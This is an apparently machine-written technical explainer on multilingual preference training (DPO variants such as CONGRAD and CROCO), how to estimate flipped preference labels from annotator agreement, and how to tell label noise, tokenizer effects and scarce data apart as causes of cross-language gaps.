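The experiment also exposed a weakness of MT-Bench, whose judge evidently gave high marks to English replies to Russian prompts. After one round of training on similarity alone, the model's Russian score rose from 6.0 to 8.2, although it answered only 30% of the Russian prompts in Russian. CAPO's Chinese and Japanese scores come from the same kind of test, so they could also be too high if training made the model switch to English more often.

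### Keeping pairs on which languages agree

Training on several languages can cause interference, where an update that helps one language harms another. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the preference pairs whose updates suit the training languages as a group, instead of using English alone as the standard.

In each round, the model writes four answers to every prompt and scores them itself, and the best and worst answers form a pair. From the second round on, a filter works in four steps:

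1. Take a running average of each language's gradients from the previous round.
2. Where the averages of two languages point in opposing directions, remove the part of each that conflicts with the other.
3. Add up the results to get a consensus direction.
4. In each language, keep the half of the pairs whose gradients are most similar to the consensus, and train on them with a version of DPO that also accounts for length.

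Suppose there are only two parameters, and the Spanish average is (1, 0) and the Korean average is (−1, 2). They conflict on the first parameter. Step 2 changes them to (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2), and the consensus is (0.8, 2.4).

Step 4 ranks pairs within each language, so Korean pairs don't compete with English ones and every language keeps half of its data. This avoids the main fault of a single loss threshold. The table gives the win rates of Llama 3 8B Instruct, after five rounds of training, against its untrained version. Hindi and Russian were not in the training data.

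| Pairs kept | Average of 10 training languages | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Half with the largest difference in score | 70.6% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Half with the most agreement between languages | 73.2% | 73.8% | 71.5% |

A random half did no better than the full set, so the improvement came from which pairs were kept. But simply keeping the pairs with the largest difference in score gave more than half of that improvement, and in Russian it did just as well as the more complex method. Li and colleagues think this rule works because small models score answers unreliably, so a large difference in score is more likely to reflect a real difference between the answers. With Gemma 2 2B, the best result was 69.2% when selecting by agreement and 67.7% when selecting by difference in score, and both fell in the fifth round.

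In principle, the agreement filter should also catch flipped labels. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its gradient, so a pair that agreed strongly with the consensus would then disagree just as strongly. But if annotators or judges make the same systematic mistake in every language, the consensus will contain it.

The filter also removes correct labels that express a local preference. One of the Chinese pairs it removed was about a special dinner. The chosen answer described a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's recipe, and the rejected answer described a Western banquet with roast beef. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is valid data. A developer who wants a model to suit Chinese users would want to keep such pairs. The filter also removed pairs involving English puns, because English wordplay teaches the model nothing useful about German.

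CM-Align (2025) also selects multilingual preference data by consistency. Tran and colleagues group it with methods that need outside help, here an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared. Any consistency check between languages has a similar weakness. It can catch a milk pair whose English label favours "throw it away" and whose Hindi label favours "boil it", but it misses the error if the Hindi label is copied from a wrong English one, because the two labels agree.

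### An English-trained judge for the model's own answers

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses a separate reward model to choose the pairs. This reward model is built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. The model being trained writes 64 answers to each prompt in the prompt's language, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer is the chosen one, and the rejected one is the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt.

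Picking two answers by their rank works even if the reward model scores answers too low in some languages. If it scores every Danish answer 3 points too low, the order of the Danish answers stays the same, and so do the two picked. A fixed cut-off for all languages would throw out many good Danish answers.

Picking answers with very different scores also makes flipped labels rarer. If the reward model's errors are random and vary as much as the answers' real quality, it will misjudge about 25% of random pairs. The error rate drops to about one in a thousand when the best of 64 answers is paired with one scoring two standard deviations below average. This benefit does not extend to consistent errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the highest-scoring of 64 will tend to be a long one.

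Zhang and colleagues trained two models on seven European languages and compared each with its original version. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the trained EuroLLM 9B won 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the trained 3-billion-parameter Aya model won 56% to 66%. With Magistral as judge, the gains were smaller, and the trained Aya did slightly worse than the original in Danish and English. Scores on tests with fixed answers mostly changed by about a point or less, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on translated answers lowered them by up to 11 points.

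The method depends on preference pairs built from the answers of the model being trained (on-policy data). Using answers from other models reduced the benefit. Generating new pairs during training, as RLOO does, brought no further improvement.

All 14 languages in the study use the Latin alphabet, so the method's success may not carry over to Hindi or Chinese. One good sign is that the reward model was 88.2% accurate across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, ten of which use other scripts. But Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models were weak on ordinary Chinese chat, so a developer should have Chinese speakers check a sample of the pairs before using the method for a Chinese chat assistant.

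Two other methods use data from the target language differently. CRPO ranks answers across languages, which requires scores that mean the same in each language. If a judge scores Hindi answers lower than equally good English ones, the ranking will teach the model to prefer English. A meta-learned version of DPO prepares a model to adapt to a new language from only 100 preference pairs. With so few pairs, the share of wrong labels can vary widely by chance. At a flip rate of 30%, anywhere from 21 to 39 of the 100 labels could easily be wrong. But two native speakers can check every label in a set this small, which is more reliable than any of the corrections in the loss.

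### Which scripts and what kind of noise?

The tests differ in how much they show about non-Latin scripts, and none of the five papers in the table seems to include an experiment with a known share of flipped labels.

| Method | What guides the training | Non-Latin-script languages tested | Controlled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Human corrections of translations | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Ukrainian | None |
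| MPO | The model's own reward gap in English | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Translation quality |
| LaCoMSA | Similarity to the model's English answers | Russian | None |
| CONGRAD | The model's own scores and agreement between languages | Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian | None |
| CROCO | A reward model trained on English preferences | None | None |

The MPO experiments come closest to testing robustness to noise. Zhao and colleagues translated the training pairs with three sizes of the NLLB translation model (600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters). MPO had the lowest attack success rate with all three, and its results changed less than those of DPO and the other methods. This is good evidence that MPO tolerates bad translations of safety data, but the experiments didn't test wrong labels in only one language. If an annotator swaps the Bengali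 labels but leaves the English ones correct, the two reward gaps have opposite signs, and MPO trains the model to prefer the unsafe Bengali answer.

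## How can a developer tell whether labels, tokenizer or scarce data cause a gap?

Suppose a model beats its pre-DPO version in 70% of English comparisons but only 55% of Hindi ones. Wrong Hindi labels, truncated Hindi answers and a shortage of Hindi text in earlier training could each explain the difference. The labels are a sensible first check because two native speakers can find a serious problem by reviewing 200 pairs. The later checks narrow down the cause, but only a controlled experiment can prove it.

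### Audit the labels

Two native speakers label the same random sample of pairs without seeing each other's choices. If each makes random mistakes at the same rate ε, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements d is therefore

d = 2ε(1 − ε), which gives ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

| Disagreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|
| 18% | 10% |
| 32% | 20% |
| 42% | 30% |
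| 48% | 40% |

If the speakers disagree on 64 of 200 pairs, d is 32% and the estimated flip rate is 20%. Allowing for sampling error, the true disagreement rate could be about 25% to 39%, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 15% to 26%. A sample of 200 pairs per language can distinguish a 20% flip rate in Hindi from 10% in English, but distinguishing 20% from 25% takes about 1,200 per language. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adds that careful and careless annotators produce similar-looking labels when most pairs are close calls, so an audit of such data needs many more pairs.

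This ε is one annotator's error rate, which can differ from the dataset's. If three annotators each mislabel 20% of examples independently and the dataset records their majority vote, only about 10% of its labels are wrong.

The recorded labels can also serve as a third labeller, and then the three error rates needn't be equal. Suppose the two speakers disagree with each other on 26% of pairs, and with the recorded labels on 34% and 38%. For each disagreement rate, take 1 − 2d, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The flip rate of the recorded labels then follows from

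(1 − 2ε)² = (0.32 × 0.24) / 0.48 = 0.16

so ε is 30%. The same calculation gives 10% and 20% for the two speakers.

### Taste, ties and shared mistakes

Real differences of taste make these estimates too high. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a single forced choice from each anonymous annotator can't reveal why people disagree. An even split on a pair could mean that everyone is guessing, that two camps firmly disagree, or that everyone finds the answers equally good.

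The audit can separate these cases if the speakers also label some pairs again after a few weeks and may answer "neither is better" on others. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting how often one person disagrees with themselves from how often two people disagree gives exactly the disagreement caused by stable differences of taste.

Suppose the speakers disagree with each other on 32% of pairs but contradict their own earlier choices on only 20%. Differences in taste then account for 12 percentage points, and putting the remaining 20% into the formula gives a flip rate of 11%. Suppose the speakers also call 20% of the pairs ties when allowed to. When forced to choose on these pairs, they pick at random and contradict themselves half the time, which accounts for 10 of the remaining 20 points. The other 10 points come from the other 80% of pairs, where the flip rate is about 7%, a third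 of the original estimate.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated annotators, whose second answers don't depend on remembering the first. But real annotators do contradict themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Some of those differences may have been reasonable, since the prompts weren't identical.

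Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Suppose both speakers wrongly favour the shorter answer on the same 20% of pairs and also make independent mistakes 5% of the time. About 23% of their labels are wrong, but they disagree on only 9.5% of pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another possible source of shared error: working conditions that change how raters judge during a session. Repeat labels may not expose either problem. A developer can look for length bias by checking whether labels correlate with answer length, and for the effects of working conditions by comparing labels from different times and conditions.

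Language models make risky second labellers because they probably share many mistakes. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models over 90%. The formula would give flip rates of about 11% and 5%, but the models may agree more often because they make the same mistakes. Models are also less dependable in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which a model's verdicts had very low agreement with people's in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

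Asking a model to judge the same content in several languages doesn't show whether labels, tokenizer or scarce data cause a gap. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, the most consistent model tested, reached a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. More consistent judgments aren't necessarily more accurate, either. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge had a kappa of 0.55 on a set of questions where it was right 56% of the time, and 0.24 on another where it was right 74% of the time.

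### What published audits add

Published agreement figures rarely fit the formula. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations for each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, kept the three that agreed most, and removed pairs with large remaining disagreements. After this filtering, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and 0.896 for the general English ones. The lower multilingual figure isn't good evidence of worse labels outside English, because a different company annotated those pairs and its annotators chose "slightly better" more often.

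*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later audited the same dataset by setting aside one annotator's choice and testing whether the others predicted it. When the others all favoured the same answer, stronger preferences predicted the missing choice better. Comparing the final label with the annotations that produced it gave 100% agreement, but that check is circular. An audit therefore needs at least one labeller who had no part in the original label.

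*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a reward model as an outside check on the labels in five public DPO datasets. In four of them, the model's preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded labels. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the 20% to 30% mismatch does not measure how many labels are flipped.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs from HH-RLHF with similar pairs whose labels seemed to conflict with them. Gemini flagged 14.9% of a random sample of training pairs, well below the published noise estimates of more than 25%. The auditing model's strictness probably explains part of the difference. When Song and colleagues repeated their test-set audit with two other models, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs.

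The test labels also need an audit. Gemini flagged 18.4% of a random sample of HH-RLHF test pairs. Label errors can create an apparent gap between languages. If a model's true reward accuracy is 80% in both English and Hindi, but 5% of the English test labels and 20% of the Hindi ones are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 77% in English and 68% in Hindi.

### Count tokens and compare margins

If the labels look sound, a developer can next count how many tokens translations of the same sentences take in each language. A high count matters mainly if the training method divides a response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does, or if a token limit cuts answers short.

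A developer can quickly measure the share of answers truncated in each language. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected human-rated answers in 47 language varieties, which averaged 692 tokens with Qwen3-4B's tokenizer, so a 512-token limit would cut off even an answer of average length. If the limit truncates 3% of English answers and 35% of Hindi ones, the developer should raise it and retrain before investigating further. Any part of the gap that disappears after retraining was due to truncation.

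Reward margins help connect the label audit with the training run. After training, the developer compares margins on Hindi pairs whose labels the native speakers confirmed with margins on pairs whose labels they rejected. Every DPO margin is zero before training, so the useful baseline is the plain difference between the two answers' log-probabilities at that point.

Song and colleagues made a similar comparison while training Qwen3.5-9B with DPO. Late in training, reward accuracy was 71% on clean pairs but only 41% on pairs that their audit had found wrong, even though the model was training on both. At step 100 the two groups had almost the same loss, so an early comparison would have missed the difference. (The model and the auditor may also share some preferences, which would exaggerate it.)

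If low Hindi margins occur mostly on rejected labels, the labels are the likely cause. If margins are also low on confirmed labels, the model isn't learning much from good Hindi data. Truncation, nearly identical answers or a model that is weak in Hindi could explain that.

### Test the model from before preference training

Running the same task on the earlier version of the model shows when the gap appeared. The scores in this table are invented.

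| English, before and after | Hindi, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 → 66 | 45 → 51 | The gap comes from earlier training |
| 60 → 66 | 58 → 59 | Preference training taught little in Hindi |
| 60 → 66 | 58 → 52 | Preference training did harm in Hindi |

Even in the third case, the labels may be correct. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a DPO dataset that contains only programming tasks. The model's score on a programming test rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, but its score on a science reasoning test fell from 55.0% to 45.1%, even though the reward model's scores conflicted with fewer labels in this dataset than in the other four. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on the same data, its science score did not fall. A developer should therefore check that the Hindi and English pairs cover the same kinds of task.

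Bits per byte can show how well the earlier model predicts Hindi text, but only when compared with another model's score on the same text. In experiments by Meister and colleagues, language explained 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, and the tokenizer explained almost none. They suggest bits per sentence on translated text as a fairer way to compare languages. For example, a model might need 1.0 bit per byte for a 100-byte English sentence and 0.5 for its 250-byte Hindi translation. Hindi looks easier per byte, but the whole sentence takes 125 bits in Hindi and 100 in English.

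If a similar-sized model predicts the same Hindi text much better, the developer's model probably had too little Hindi training text or an unsuitable tokenizer. These two causes are hard to separate in a finished model, because a tokenizer that splits Hindi into many tokens also reduces how much Hindi text fits into a fixed training budget.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The experiment needs the same preference pairs in every language, with labels that native speakers have checked. Without that check, flipping the same number of labels in each language would add less noise where the labels were worse, because more of the flips would correct existing mistakes. The corrected translations that Pokharel and colleagues used are another source of pairs whose correct ranking is mostly known, once the developer removes the translations that the editor left unchanged.

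A reasonable design would have these parts:

- Five versions of the text: English, Turkish, Hindi, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic.
- Three flip rates (0%, 20% and 40%), with the labels of the same pairs swapped in every version.
- Two starting models that differ only in their tokenizers, one of which splits Cyrillic and Devanagari much more finely.
- Three training runs for each combination, which makes 90 runs, with a token limit high enough to keep every answer whole.

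Serbian is useful because people write it in both alphabets and software can convert one to the other almost letter for letter. The conversion that Dixit and Dixit used was much less reliable. Whitehouse and colleagues include romanised versions of some languages normally written in other scripts, but they have only about 140 pairs per variety, which suits testing better than training.

The result to look for is an interaction, meaning that the harm from added noise depends on the script:

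interaction = (win rate lost to flips in Cyrillic) − (win rate lost to flips in Latin letters)

| Serbian text (invented results) | No flips | 20% flipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Cyrillic, if noise does equal harm | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Cyrillic, if noise does more harm | 66% | 55% | 11 points |

In the last row the interaction is 5 points. The 4-point gap without flips exists before any labels change, so it isn't evidence about noise. If the interaction appears only with the tokenizer that splits Cyrillic finely, token splitting is the likely cause. If it appears with both tokenizers, the model may have seen less Serbian in Cyrillic. To rule that out, the developer would have to train the starting models on equal amounts of the same Serbian text in each alphabet. A claim about non-Latin scripts in general would need the same result in several of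 them.

The developer should also decide beforehand whether to measure harm in percentage points or as a share of the gain from training. Suppose flipped labels lower the win rate against the starting model from 70% to 62% in Latin letters and from 60% to 55% in Cyrillic. Cyrillic loses fewer points, but it loses half of its gain over the 50% baseline, while Latin loses 40%.

Detecting a 5-point interaction takes a large test. With 1,000 prompts per win rate, chance alone can shift the interaction by about 6 points either way, and with 4,000 prompts by about 3. Meister and colleagues have released suitable models for 31 languages, so a developer wouldn't have to train new ones. These models would first need training to follow instructions, and because they have only 1.27 billion parameters, a larger model might respond differently.

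### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Speakers often contradict themselves, with few ties | Relabel a small dataset, or use a noise-tolerant loss such as UDPO on a large one |
| Speakers are consistent but disagree with each other | Decide whose preferences the model should follow, and don't treat the rest as noise |
| Many pairs are ties | Drop them or give them less weight |
| Labels follow length or another habit | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel the affected pairs |
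| Many answers exceed the token limit | Raise the limit |
| Margins are small only with a loss that divides by tokens | Use plain DPO or set a separate target for each language |
| The gap existed before preference training | Add text in the language or start from a stronger model |

Fixing labels alone may close only a small part of a gap. Song and colleagues swapped the labels of 2,890 HH-RLHF training pairs, deleted another 974, and retrained the model from scratch. Reward accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. They had changed only 2.4% of the dataset, about a sixth of the pairs that their random sample suggests are wrong.
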